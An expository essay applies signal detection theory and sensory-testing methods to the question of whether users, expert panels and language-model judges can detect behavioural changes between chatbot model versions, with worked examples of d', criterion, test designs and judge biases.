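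A threshold therefore applies only to one observer doing one task with one kind of stimulus. Lasky describes a candy company that wants to use cheaper ingredients and tests how far it can change a chocolate bar before customers notice. An AI company that compresses a model has a similar question, but it can't rely on a threshold measured for another product. Even an observer who can spot 20 extra words when comparing two replies side by side may not notice that replies have grown by 20 words since last week.

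Thresholds based on "different" answers have another weakness. Someone who called every pair different would appear to detect the tiniest change.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Early psychophysicists hoped to train observers out of such habits, and checked for them with *catch trials*, in which there was nothing to detect. According to Appalachian State University's course notes *Theory of Signal Detectability*, researchers gradually accepted that bias was probably unavoidable and that they should measure it separately. Signal detection theory, which engineers had used to distinguish aircraft from noise on radar, let them do so.

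Applied to language models, the theory describes a reader who sees pairs of replies. A *changed* pair has one reply from the old model and one from the new, while an *unchanged* pair has two replies from the same model. Each pair gives the reader an impression of difference, which can be weak or strong. Assume that its strength follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for unchanged pairs and d' for changed ones. The reader says "different" whenever the strength exceeds some cutoff k.

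The *hit rate* H is the share of changed pairs that the reader calls different, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of unchanged pairs that the reader calls different. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The share of unchanged pairs above the cutoff gives z(F) = −k, and the share of changed pairs above it gives z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cutoff:

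d' = z(H) − z(F)

This is the reader's sensitivity, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A neutral reader would put the cutoff halfway between them, at d'/2. The criterion c is the distance from that midpoint to the actual cutoff:

c = k − d'/2 = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A positive c means the reader is reluctant to say "different", and a negative c means the reader says it readily. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, use the same formulas and warn that some researchers leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning.

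Take two readers, Ruth and Omar.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 30% | 60% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 1.282 |
| z(F) | −0.524 | 0.253 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.77 |

Omar catches more of the real changes, but he distinguishes the models no better than Ruth does. If he became stricter until his c was 0, he would have about 70% hits and 30% false alarms, just like her. Percent correct would misleadingly make him seem the worse judge, because if half of the pairs are changed, Ruth is right 70% of the time and Omar 65%. A company that counted only complaints would make the opposite mistake and think him the better judge. Even if it left its model alone, 100 users like Omar would send 60 complaints, and 100 like Ruth would send 30.

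The invented chatbot test from the first section works the same way. With 1,000 mistaken claims per version, d' was about 1.6 whether the rule required a rise of one point or three. The stricter rule changed only c, from about −0.3 to 0.8. Testing each version on 10,000 claims raised d' to about 5.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe several cases in which people mistook a change in criterion for a change in ability. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become more reluctant to reject things, so trying to sharpen their perception would fail. Radiologists who disagreed about the same X-ray differed partly in how much evidence they required. The profession responded by having them check every image with a lenient criterion and then recheck the positives with a strict one. When judges define "reasonable doubt" differently, jurors' readiness to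 convict changes, but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

To apply this to the experiments on copying, researchers would need questions with right answers. They could mix images that an artist had copied with some that merely looked alike, and check whether a story about the artist's hard work changed d' or c.

The formulas hold only if both distributions are normal and equally wide. Otherwise, d' can change with the criterion even when the reader's ability stays the same. Researchers can detect this from confidence ratings, where each level of confidence acts as a separate criterion, but not from yes-or-no answers. The formulas also fail when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The most common remedy is to replace a perfect score on n pairs with (n − 0.5)/n, so 20 hits out of 20 count as 97.5%.

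### Four ways to ask

In the *same-different* design, the observer sees a pair and says whether its members are the same or different. An observer who can't tell the members apart will say "different" equally often for pairs that differ (hits) and pairs that don't (false alarms), and will be right half of the time if half of the pairs are identical. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, a review of taste tests, compare the observer's standard to a yardstick. If two samples seem further apart than the yardstick's length, the observer calls them "different". That length varies between people, and over time for the same person.

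In *two-alternative forced choice*, the observer gets one sample of each kind and picks the one with more of some quality, such as the sweeter drink or the more flattering reply. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Because the observer doesn't have to decide whether the samples differ, a general readiness to say "different" has no effect. People may still favor the first or second position, so researchers randomize the order. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test how well people and language models distinguish human from AI answers. The drawback is that the researcher has to know which quality to ask about.

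The *ABX* design, which two Bell Labs researchers described in 1950, avoids this. The observer gets one sample from each of two sources, labeled A and B, and a third, X, that comes from one of those sources at random, and has to say which source X came from. Guessing is again right 50% of the time. In audio tests, X can be an exact repeat of A or B. With language models, X has to be a fresh reply, because otherwise the observer could identify it by matching the words.

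In a *triangle* test, the observer gets three samples, two from one source and one from the other, and picks the odd one out. Someone who guesses will be right one time in three on average. In *Replacing Corn and Wheat in Layer Diets with Hulless Oats*, a study of eggs from hens on different diets, close to half of the panelists picked out the egg from hens fed oats, which corresponds to a d' of 1.4 to 1.5. Only about half of those who were right felt sure of their answer, so people can detect a difference without being confident that they have.

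The same ability produces very different scores in these designs. Christensen's *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR* gives formulas that convert d' to the expected proportion of correct answers. For a two-alternative choice, that proportion is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The table uses a d' of 1 between two products and treats ABX as a duo-trio test, which is closely related.

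| Design | Chance level | Correct answers when d' = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative choice, quality named | 50% | 76% |
| ABX | 50% | 58% |
| Triangle | 33% | 42% |

Scores are lower in the ABX and triangle designs because observers must judge how far apart the samples are without knowing which quality to attend to. Same-different tests have the same difficulty. If the d' between the products is 1 and the observer's cutoff for calling a pair different gives 30% false alarms, the observer would call only about 41% of the changed pairs different. Putting those two rates into the simple formula gives 0.3 rather than 1, because the formula measures how well the observer separates changed pairs from unchanged ones. Figures from different designs are comparable only after a conversion that accounts for the observer's strategy.

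All four designs require *blinding*, meaning that the observer doesn't know which source produced which sample. Otherwise, people who believe that a model has become worse may find evidence of it, as the experiments on copying suggest. Small cues can undermine blinding. Makers of an early ABX switch for audio equipment found that switching from A to a different device caused a brief silence, while switching from A to an X that was also A did not, so listeners could tell whether X was A. They fixed this by adding the same short gap to every switch. Response speed could similarly reveal which chatbot produced a sample.

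Same-different tests also require unchanged pairs, the modern form of catch trials. Without them, researchers can't measure the false-alarm rate, and Omar's 90% would look like excellent perception. For language models, an unchanged pair must be two separate replies from the same model. If the two texts were identical, a reader could get a perfect score by answering "different" whenever the wording of a pair differed at all.

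### Telling weak detection from guessing

Someone who gets 6 out of 10 right in an ABX test may have detected a difference or may have been lucky. The usual standard is a score that a guesser would reach at most 5% of the time. In ten trials, that means nine correct answers, because a guesser gets eight or more about 5.5% of the time. The table shows how rarely someone with a weak but real ability meets this standard in short tests.

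| Two-way trials | Correct answers needed | How often someone who is truly right 60% of the time succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% |
| 30 | 20 | 29% |
| 60 | 37 | 45% |
| 160 | 91 | 81% |

An observer who is right only 55% of the time needs about 620 trials to have an 80% chance of passing the test. A ten-trial test will nearly always miss this ability, so a failed test is little evidence about whether two models differ. For triangle tests, FAO's *Triangle Test for Difference* lists the required scores as 7 correct out of 10, 15 out of 30, and 27 out of 60.

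The number of trials needed depends heavily on the test design. With a d' of 1 between the products, a two-alternative test needs about 23 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a triangle test about 200 and an ABX test about 225. If engineers suspect that an update made a model more flattering, asking readers which reply is more flattering takes far fewer trials than asking whether they can tell the two models apart. But if the update changed something else, the flattery test could miss it completely.

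Longer tests make people tired and careless, so researchers usually spread the trials over many observers. They then have to look at the group's results as a whole. If 100 people who can't tell two models apart each take a ten-trial test, about one will get nine or more right by chance and may sincerely report having noticed a difference.

### Comparing with a memory

Users whose chatbot changes overnight have to compare today's replies with their memory of earlier ones, which is harder than comparing two versions side by side. Wichchukit and O'Mahony explain that a taster who compares a sample with one tasted earlier may be relying on a fading and distorted memory, which lowers performance. They also describe a test of six margarines in which panelists had to say whether each sample was the target product. Panelists did better after tasting all six beforehand than after tasting only the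 target, even though in the second case they could retaste the target whenever they liked. Knowing the alternatives seems to have helped more than a fresh reminder of the target.

People can also miss very large changes if something interrupts their view, which is called *change blindness*. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions. Two people then carried a door between them, and a different person took the stranger's place. About half of the pedestrians went on giving directions without noticing. People normally notice a change because something moves or flickers, but an interruption hides that signal, so they have to rely on memory. The hours between two chatbot sessions are a much longer interruption than a passing door. Reading text differs from looking at a scene, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many chatbot users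 would miss a change, but it is a reason to expect people to detect fewer changes from memory than in a side-by-side comparison.

### A blind test of an old model against a new one

These methods suggest how a company or an outside researcher could test whether people can tell an old model from its replacement.

The prompts should form two sets. One should be a random sample of real requests, which shows what people would notice in ordinary use. The other should cover topics where a change could do harm, such as medicines, because a random sample may contain very few requests about them. The researcher should analyze the sets separately, since an average over both would describe neither ordinary use nor the risky cases.

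For each prompt, the researcher collects several fresh replies from each model, using the same system prompt and settings. One reply from each is a poor basis for comparison, as researchers interviewed by Reif and colleagues found. It would be better to show readers five replies on the left and five on the right, and ask whether the same model wrote both sets. If readers averaged their impressions perfectly, using five replies would multiply d' by √5, raising a d' of 0.4 to about 0.9, but real readers will gain less.

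Suppose 60 people each judge 40 such comparisons. Twenty compare the old model with the new, and the other 20 are controls, ten comparing the old model with itself and ten comparing the new model with itself. The test needs both kinds of control because the new model's replies may vary more than the old model's. Two sets of replies from the new model would then look less alike than two sets from the old, and readers could mistake this variety for a change of model.

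The display should hide the models' names and show text at a fixed speed. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* warns that a triangle test works only if the change under study is the sole difference between the products. For chatbots, the change under study depends on the question being tested. If the new model uses more bullet points, a test of what users would notice should keep them, but a test of whether the advice itself has changed should use the same format for both models' replies.

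What people do before a test also affects how well they detect differences. In a milk experiment that Wichchukit and O'Mahony review, consumers who first rated samples for liking, freshness and similar qualities told the milks apart better than those who first rated how similar samples were to a reference. Chatbot users might likewise tell replies apart better if they first used some for tasks of their own. This is a guess based on the milk experiment, but it would be easy to check.

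The researcher should then repeat the test with conversations of different lengths, say one, five and thirty turns. Replaying the same user messages to both models keeps the conversations comparable, but the later messages may no longer fit what the model has said. Letting people write their own messages is more realistic, but no two conversations will match, so the researcher needs more of them to detect the same difference. Some changes depend on more than length. The forgetfulness bug in Claude Code, for example, began only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test of thirty quick turns would have missed it.

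A second group could see the left-hand replies a week before the right-hand ones and answer the same question. The difference in d' between the groups would measure how much harder it is for users to detect a change when they have to remember the old model's replies instead of seeing them next to the new model's. The researcher could also give the same comparisons to experts or to model judges.

For each person, the researcher calculates d' and c. With 20 changed and 20 unchanged comparisons, these estimates are rough. Someone with Ruth's scores would have a d' of 1.05, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.9. Averaging d' over 60 people gives a much narrower interval. Merging everyone's answers before calculating is riskier, because it mixes people with different criteria. Ruth and Omar together have 80% hits and 45% false alarms, which gives a d' of 0.97, lower than either person's own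 d'. The analysis should also account for differences between prompts, since 60 verdicts on one prompt are weak evidence about the others.

The researcher should fix the number of comparisons and the rule for success in advance. A d' near zero does not by itself show that two models are equivalent. To show equivalence, the researcher needs an equivalence margin (the largest difference that still counts as no meaningful change) and enough data to rule out any larger difference.

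### Where text differs from taste and sound

A researcher can make a tone louder in steps until a listener notices the change, but text doesn't vary along a single scale like loudness. One model's replies may be longer, warmer and less accurate than another's, and these differences have no common unit, so neither a just noticeable difference nor Weber's law has a clear meaning for "behavior" as a whole. A researcher can build an artificial scale, for instance by replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of the old model's replies with the new model's and finding the share at which readers notice a difference. The resulting threshold would apply only to that pair of models.

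This problem affects sensitivity less than thresholds, because d' can be calculated from right and wrong answers without any physical measurement. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used the same idea in the 1920s to scale differences that no instrument can measure, such as people's preferences. But a d' of zero doesn't show why an observer failed. Zhao and colleagues point out that the texts may contain no usable difference, or the observer may miss one that is there.

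Variation in one feature can also make another harder to judge. Lee and colleagues found that people's estimates of a mark's tilt were little better than random when its area also varied. Changes in the length or format of a model's responses might similarly hide a change in accuracy, though nobody seems to have measured this for model updates.

Results also may not carry over from one kind of difference to another. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe experiments in which people looked for the odd one out among four color-coded maps. Rainbow colors worked best when the odd map differed in its overall pattern, but shades of a single color worked best when it differed in one small area, even though the task was the same. They argue that such reversals make most findings about perception hard to generalize. So for language models, a high d' on everyday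 questions does not guarantee a high d' on, say, legal ones.

The length of each trial is also a problem. A taster gets the whole sample in one sip, but a model's habit of agreeing with its user may become apparent only over weeks if no single reply seems odd. Each trial would then take weeks, and a participant could complete only a few.

Participants in a blind test know what to look for. Wichchukit and O'Mahony argue that small variations in food that nobody would notice while eating become important once tasters concentrate on tiny differences. Ordinary users are not told what to look for, so they may overlook changes that they could easily detect in a test. They can also suspect changes that never happened, and without control pairs, they cannot measure their own false-alarm rate.

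## What ordinary users and experts notice

A company that wants people to judge an update to its chatbot can ask its users or *expert testers*, people with training or long practice in judging model behavior or in the subject of the answers. Engineers who test audio and television equipment and companies that test food have faced the same choice for decades, and they have not all chosen the same way.

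### Panels for sound, pictures and food

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency behind many broadcasting standards, has a standard for testing audio systems whose faults are barely audible. The current edition, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), allows only listeners with expertise in detecting such faults to take part, and their expertise matters more as the quality of the system rises.

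Each listener switches freely among three clips. Clip A is the original recording. Clips B and C are the original again and the processed recording, in random order. The listener grades both against A, from 5.0 (imperceptible) to 1.0 (very annoying). The organizers may discard a listener's grades if the listener cannot tell which of B and C is the original, but never for disagreeing with the average.

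ITU uses experts because people live with a system for a long time and under many conditions, so they may eventually notice faults they would miss in an afternoon. The demanding test is meant to find those faults first, more than to predict what the public would hear in the same test. Justice Strong rejected experts in *Gorham* because they see differences that buyers never will, but ITU wants them to catch differences that buyers may notice later.

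Under the standard, listeners practice on the recordings before grading and discuss the faults in small groups, which can turn some people with little initial ability into experts for that test. Even experts' memory for sound is unreliable over more than a short time, so the original stays available throughout, and switching between recordings takes about 40 milliseconds. By contrast, someone giving a new chatbot a "vibe check" usually has only an impression of the old one to compare it with.

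ITU's *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) allows expert or non-expert observers, depending on the purpose of the test, and normally requires at least 15. It defines experts as people who know the picture faults the system may introduce. People who have worked closely on the system may not take part. The same rule in AI testing would exclude many of a company's own testers.

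Food companies usually have trained panels find and describe differences between products, and ask untrained consumers which product they like. Training makes people less suitable for judging preference, because someone who has spent weeks learning to detect a faint bitterness no longer tastes food the way customers do. Using both groups separates detecting a difference from deciding whether it matters, and the studies of AI output suggest that chatbot providers need to do the same.

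### What each group looks for

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked ten experts and ten lay users to write their own rules for judging a chatbot's answers. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The lay users had previously seen a dietitian or nutritionist or had help from a tutor. Everyone wrote rules after reading a request to the chatbot and revised them after seeing three answers. Five language models did the same.

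For a request about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted only products with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar. A lay user wanted every ingredient and nutrition fact listed. One model's rule required "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars but gave no limit. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 rules each about diet safety and none about layout, while the lay users averaged 1.8 about layout and none about safety. An update that improved the headings but began to recommend risky diets would therefore pass the lay users' rules more easily than the dietitians'.

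The models' rules mostly repeated the request or described what was already in the answers. After reading the answers, one dietitian added a rule against two diets that an answer had recommended and the models had not flagged. Sometimes the models' rules directly contradicted the dietitians' preferences. Under one model's rule, an answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

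Reading the answers also changed the experts' standards. The dietitians went from no rules about layout to an average of 1.4, often because they had just seen a layout they liked. The averages are rough because each group had only ten people, but the shift is a good reason to have experts write their rules before they see a new model's replies, since those replies may influence the standards used to judge the model.

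Lay and expert readers of literary writing differ in a similar way. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) collected written reasons from people choosing between human and AI prose. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was "easier to follow". Experts, nearly all of them from graduate writing programs, discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. Both groups read the same passages, so much of the difference lay in what they considered relevant.

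### Practice with chatbots

Experts do not always need formal training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge whether nonfiction articles were written by a person or a language model. Five often used language models for writing, and the other four used them rarely, never, or only for other things. None received training or feedback.

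In the first test, on 60 articles, the five frequent users caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The other four caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%. Those averages correspond to a signal-detection sensitivity (d') of roughly 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others. Yet the second group rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, close to the frequent users' 4.39, so a user's confidence is weak evidence of whether they have noticed anything.

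The infrequent users often relied on the wrong clues. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The infrequent users also thought that people write more grammatically than models, when the reverse is true.

However, the frequent users' knowledge could go out of date. One of them relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Anthropic's Claude. They caught 96.7% of the articles by GPT-4o and wrongly flagged none of the human ones, but when the AI articles came from Claude, they caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. Another took informality as a sign of a human author and caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers had o1-pro disguise its style.

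A majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, because they seldom made the same mistake. A company that relies on one experienced tester to compare an old model with its replacement takes a much greater risk than one that asks five. The success rates may not carry over to that comparison, because Russell and colleagues used models from 2024 and telling AI from human writing is probably easier than telling two versions of a model apart. The danger of relying on outdated clues probably does carry over, since new models make old clues unreliable.

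### Ratings of the same replies

The clearest comparison on recent chatbot replies concerns emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers looked for *soothing*, which comforts the writer, *reframing*, which offers another way to see the situation, and *endorsing*, which agrees with the writer's account of who or what is to blame.

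Model judges scored nearly 9,000 replies. Replies in the friend and therapist roles were both more soothing than the default, but friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while therapist replies did the opposite. To see whether people noticed, the researchers had two clinically trained raters code 60 of the replies. They also had 94 American adults rate 90 replies, including those 60, with about three lay ratings per reply. The table compares the lay majority's verdicts with the experts' verdicts in cases where both experts agreed. The last two columns show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published rates.

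| Behavior | Lay raters marked it when present | Lay raters marked it when absent | Sensitivity, d' | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 41% | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Reframing | 67% | 20% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 14% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The lay raters caught 60% of the endorsement that both experts found, but the sample is small (18 of 30 cases, with a 95% interval from 42% to 75%). They were about equally able to tell replies with a behavior from replies without it for all three behaviors. They were more willing to call a reply soothing than to say that it endorsed someone's view, so it is too strong to say that they cannot see endorsement. Flagging a reply when any one of three lay raters marks endorsement, instead of requiring two, should catch more of it but also produce more false alarms.

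The lay raters also found the three kinds of reply almost equally helpful, rating the default 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They could partly tell the roles apart, naming the right one 48% of the time when guessing would give 33%, but the difference barely affected how helpful they found the replies. A company that switched its chatbot from the therapist's manner to the friend's and tracked only helpfulness ratings would probably conclude that nothing important had happened.

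It is less clear whether that conclusion would be wrong. Chi and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected anyone, and they acknowledge that agreeing with someone who was really treated unfairly can be appropriate. Their lay raters were also reading about other people's troubles, and someone in distress might notice endorsement even less, or care about it more.

In fiction, experts and general readers disagreed about which text was better. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed pairs of excerpts to 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 general readers with college educations. In each pair, a trained writer wrote one excerpt and an AI model wrote the other, both imitating the same famous author. At first the models worked only from instructions and examples. Later the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT,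 training it further on each author's complete works.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that trained readers chose the human excerpt in 82.7% of comparisons before the model was fine-tuned, but chose the AI excerpt in 62% afterward. General readers already leaned toward the AI on writing quality, choosing it 50% to 62% of the time depending on the model, and fine-tuning raised this to about 70%. Fine-tuning thus reversed the trained readers' preference but only strengthened the general readers' preference.

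Before fine-tuning, trained readers were less likely to choose excerpts that a commercial detector recognized as AI, partly because of the clichés in them. General readers did not penalize these excerpts, so they either missed the models' habitual style or did not mind it. Fine-tuning cut the share of AI excerpts that the detector caught from 97% to 3%. A preference vote cannot show whether someone overlooked a cliché or enjoyed it, so a company that wants to know what its users notice has to ask them separately.

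### How far experts agree

Experts are a poor standard if they cannot agree. The usual measures of agreement are kappa and the intraclass correlation. For both, 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means one rater's answers barely help predict another's. The two measures are not strictly comparable, so only large differences in the table are meaningful. The table's last row comes from *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study in which people rated AI analyses of lung-cancer data.

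| What people judged | Agreement among experts | Agreement among non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing (Chi and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Endorsing (Chi and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Writing quality before fine-tuning (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Writing quality after fine-tuning (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Quality of medical analyses (*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*) | −0.15 | 0.11 |

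Experts usually agree more than lay raters do, but the two experts in the lung-cancer study differed by an average of 0.67 points on overall quality, while the two kinds of AI system being compared differed by only 0.39. Replacing one expert with the other could have changed the result.

How much experts agree depends heavily on the question. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts answer 21 questions about supportive conversations between people. Median agreement on individual questions ranged from fair to very high, with an overall median of 0.58. Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's feelings (0.76), which they could check against the words. They agreed much less on whether the reply communicated an understanding of those feelings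 (0.29). So experts may be quite reliable at noticing that a new model asks fewer questions, but unreliable at judging whether it has become less understanding.

Experts sometimes disagree for reasons that better instructions wouldn't fix. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats this disagreement as something researchers should study, and cites earlier work in which majority votes erased real differences between raters. Two dietitians may notice the same change in a chatbot's advice and disagree about whether it is safe. Averaging their scores would hide that disagreement from the company that has to decide.

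How experts are identified also matters. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students with expertise in English, who were not native speakers, were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the recruitment website's label didn't make clear that the expertise they wanted was in linguistics. A short test with known answers would have been a better way to choose the experts.

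### What users meet that panels don't

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short texts. Chi and colleagues scored only first replies, and Chakrabarty and colleagues used excerpts of at most 450 words. Such tests suit experts, who know what to look for in a single reply. The tests leave out the main advantage of users, who work with a model for hours on tasks they understand and make requests no tester thought of.

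Suppose an update makes a chatbot give one dangerous answer in every 10,000 conversations. Twenty experts who each read 100 conversations together have an 18% chance of seeing at least one. If users hold ten million conversations a day, about 1,000 of those conversations will include a dangerous answer on the first day. More training for the experts wouldn't help much, because they would still read too few conversations.

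But people can encounter a fault without noticing that the model has changed. Each of those 1,000 people sees one bad answer, may not recognize it as bad, and doesn't know whether the old version would have given it too. Someone has to collect their reports and compare them with the old version's record. Users can supply the rare cases, and experts can then judge whether the answers are dangerous.

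Users' ratings also depend on things that have little to do with quality. The lay raters of emotional support rated the more agreeable friend about as highly as the therapist. In an experiment with a photo-matching tool, people rated the tool as slightly more accurate when it returned longer lists of results, although many of the extra results were wrong. If chatbot users respond to length the same way, a model that pads its answers could gain approval without becoming more useful.

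### Which user is ordinary?

A company that relies on "the ordinary user" still has to choose which users to ask. The people in Russell and colleagues' first test were all users or potential users of chatbots, and their accuracy ranged from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Samples of daily users and occasional users could give opposite answers about whether a model's style had changed.

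Readers also differ in taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) seeks to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the reverse. It groups readers by what they value in a text and finds two main types. One consists largely of lay readers, who value accessible and linguistically rich prose. Whether readers prefer AI stories to human ones in a study then depends partly on how many of each type the researcher recruits. ITU notes a similar problem in television, where differences in skill can change the results even among non-expert panels. It therefore asks researchers to describe their panels as fully as possible, for instance by age, gender, education and occupation.

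People can also want different things from the same tool. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) studied Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where people use facial recognition to identify soldiers in photographs. In 2023 the site added a newer model and let users switch between it and the old one. Ten regular users kept diaries for two weeks while they investigated ten photos each. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19.

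The new model returned far fewer results. Some users were glad to have less to scroll through, but one enjoyed the search more when the right face might be "buried way down the results page". An average rating would have shown a modest improvement and hidden that the update removed part of what some regular users came for.

### Was there an update at all?

Those ten users knew there were two models. Mohanty and colleagues hid the switch between models in their other experiment. They recruited 252 people online, and each used a copy of the site's search page for eight rounds. The software chose the old or the new model at random in each round. From the second round on, people said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous round.

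Participants were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When the model had changed, 57% said it had, but 62% also said it had changed when it had not. The researchers describe people as better at identifying a change than at recognizing that nothing had changed, but a tendency to say "different" would produce the same pattern. Participants' sensitivity was about −0.1, practically zero.

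The failure is striking because the old model returned an average of 378 results and the new one 20, and the page displayed the counts for both rounds when it asked for a comparison. But nearly every round used a new photo, so the results would have varied even with the same model. People relied mainly on how accurate the results seemed, and differences in the counts or the speed did not predict their answers. Chatbot users face a similar difficulty because they rarely ask the same question twice.

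The same people still rated the new model as more accurate than the old one, without knowing which they were using. The averages were 33.6 and 18.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. So a company that compared many ratings of each version could detect a change even if no individual user could reliably report one.

Users who know a model has been updated may still describe the change inaccurately. In the diary study, one user thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one considered a wider range of features. One said the old model was slower, although both took the same time to retrieve results. Another saw little difference between them.

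The study tested a facial recognition tool, and people who had used it for eight rounds may be worse judges than someone who has worked with the same chatbot every day for a year. Still, a false-alarm rate of 62% makes complaints after a suspected update hard to interpret on their own. A provider would need to know how many similar complaints arrive in weeks when it has changed nothing.

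## Language models as judges of difference

Experts can read only a small share of the replies that an update might have changed, so companies and researchers give much of the reading to model judges, which can compare thousands of pairs. A model judge's errors are also easier to measure than a user's, because testers can include as many unchanged pairs as they like.

### From a pair of replies to a verdict

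*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a single judgment as five inputs and one output. The inputs are the user's question, the two replies, the instructions to the judge, and settings such as the judge's temperature and the order of the replies. The output is "A", "B" or "tie". The judge samples its verdict like any other text, so the same inputs can produce different verdicts.

The instructions usually contain a rubric listing what should count, and they can also set how large a difference must be to count. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses two sets of instructions. The neutral set asks for the reply that better answers the request, or a tie if the two are about equally good. The strict set allows a winner only if its advantage would matter in use, and adds "Treat small stylistic or wording differences as a tie". The strict wording is meant to raise the judge's criterion, so a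 report that a judge found two models equivalent means little without the instructions.

Whether a judge detects a difference also depends on whether it scores replies separately or compares them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored replies one at a time from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied. GPT-5 then directly compared 3,662 pairs that had tied although one reply was better by the study's reference standard. It picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. A company whose judge scores each reply separately may miss changes that the same judge would catch side by side.

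Some protocols forbid ties, which hides how often the judge found no difference. Suppose a judge that must pick a winner chooses the new model's reply 60% of the time. It may have preferred the new reply in 60% of pairs and the old one in 40%. Or it may have found no difference in 80% of pairs, split those evenly, and preferred the new reply in the remaining 20%. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that forced choices alone cannot distinguish these cases, however many there are.

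Researchers usually summarize the verdicts as a win rate. Averaging over many pairs reduces random error but not consistent bias. Suppose the judge picks the longer of two equally good replies 55% of the time, and the new model's replies are always longer. Over 1,000 pairs, the new model will typically win about 55%, which is about three standard errors above an even split, even though its replies are no better.

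### Position, length and familiarity

*Position bias* is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three small models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The Llama model gave inconsistent verdicts across the two orders on 76.2% of pairs, the Qwen model on 44.4% and the Gemini model on 25.3%. Some of these verdicts might have changed on a second run in the same order, so the figures probably overstate the effect of position.

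Position bias works like a shift in criterion. Suppose the new model's replies are better, and a judge picks them 80% of the time when they come first but 50% when they come second. The judge then answers "first" in 80% of the pairs where that is correct (hits) and in 50% of the pairs where it is wrong (false alarms). The usual formulas give a sensitivity (d') of 0.84 and a criterion (c) of −0.42. With the same sensitivity and no bias, the judge would be right 66% of the time in either order. A test that used only one order would have shown a large advantage for the new model if its replies came first and no advantage if they came second.

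A common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a win only if the two verdicts agree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. This stops position from favoring either model overall, but it doesn't make the verdict on a single pair reliable. If the two verdicts were independent, the judge in the example would record a win for the better model 40% of the time, a win for the worse one 10% of the time and a tie 50% of the time. Given two identical replies, it would still name a winner about 45% of the time, though neither copy would win more often in the long run.

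Identical pairs test whether a judge reports differences that don't exist, because any verdict except "tie" is a false alarm. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses them to measure position bias, and *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* includes pairs of empty replies. But a judge may pass this test just by detecting that the two texts match, so researchers also need pairs of separate replies from the same unchanged model.

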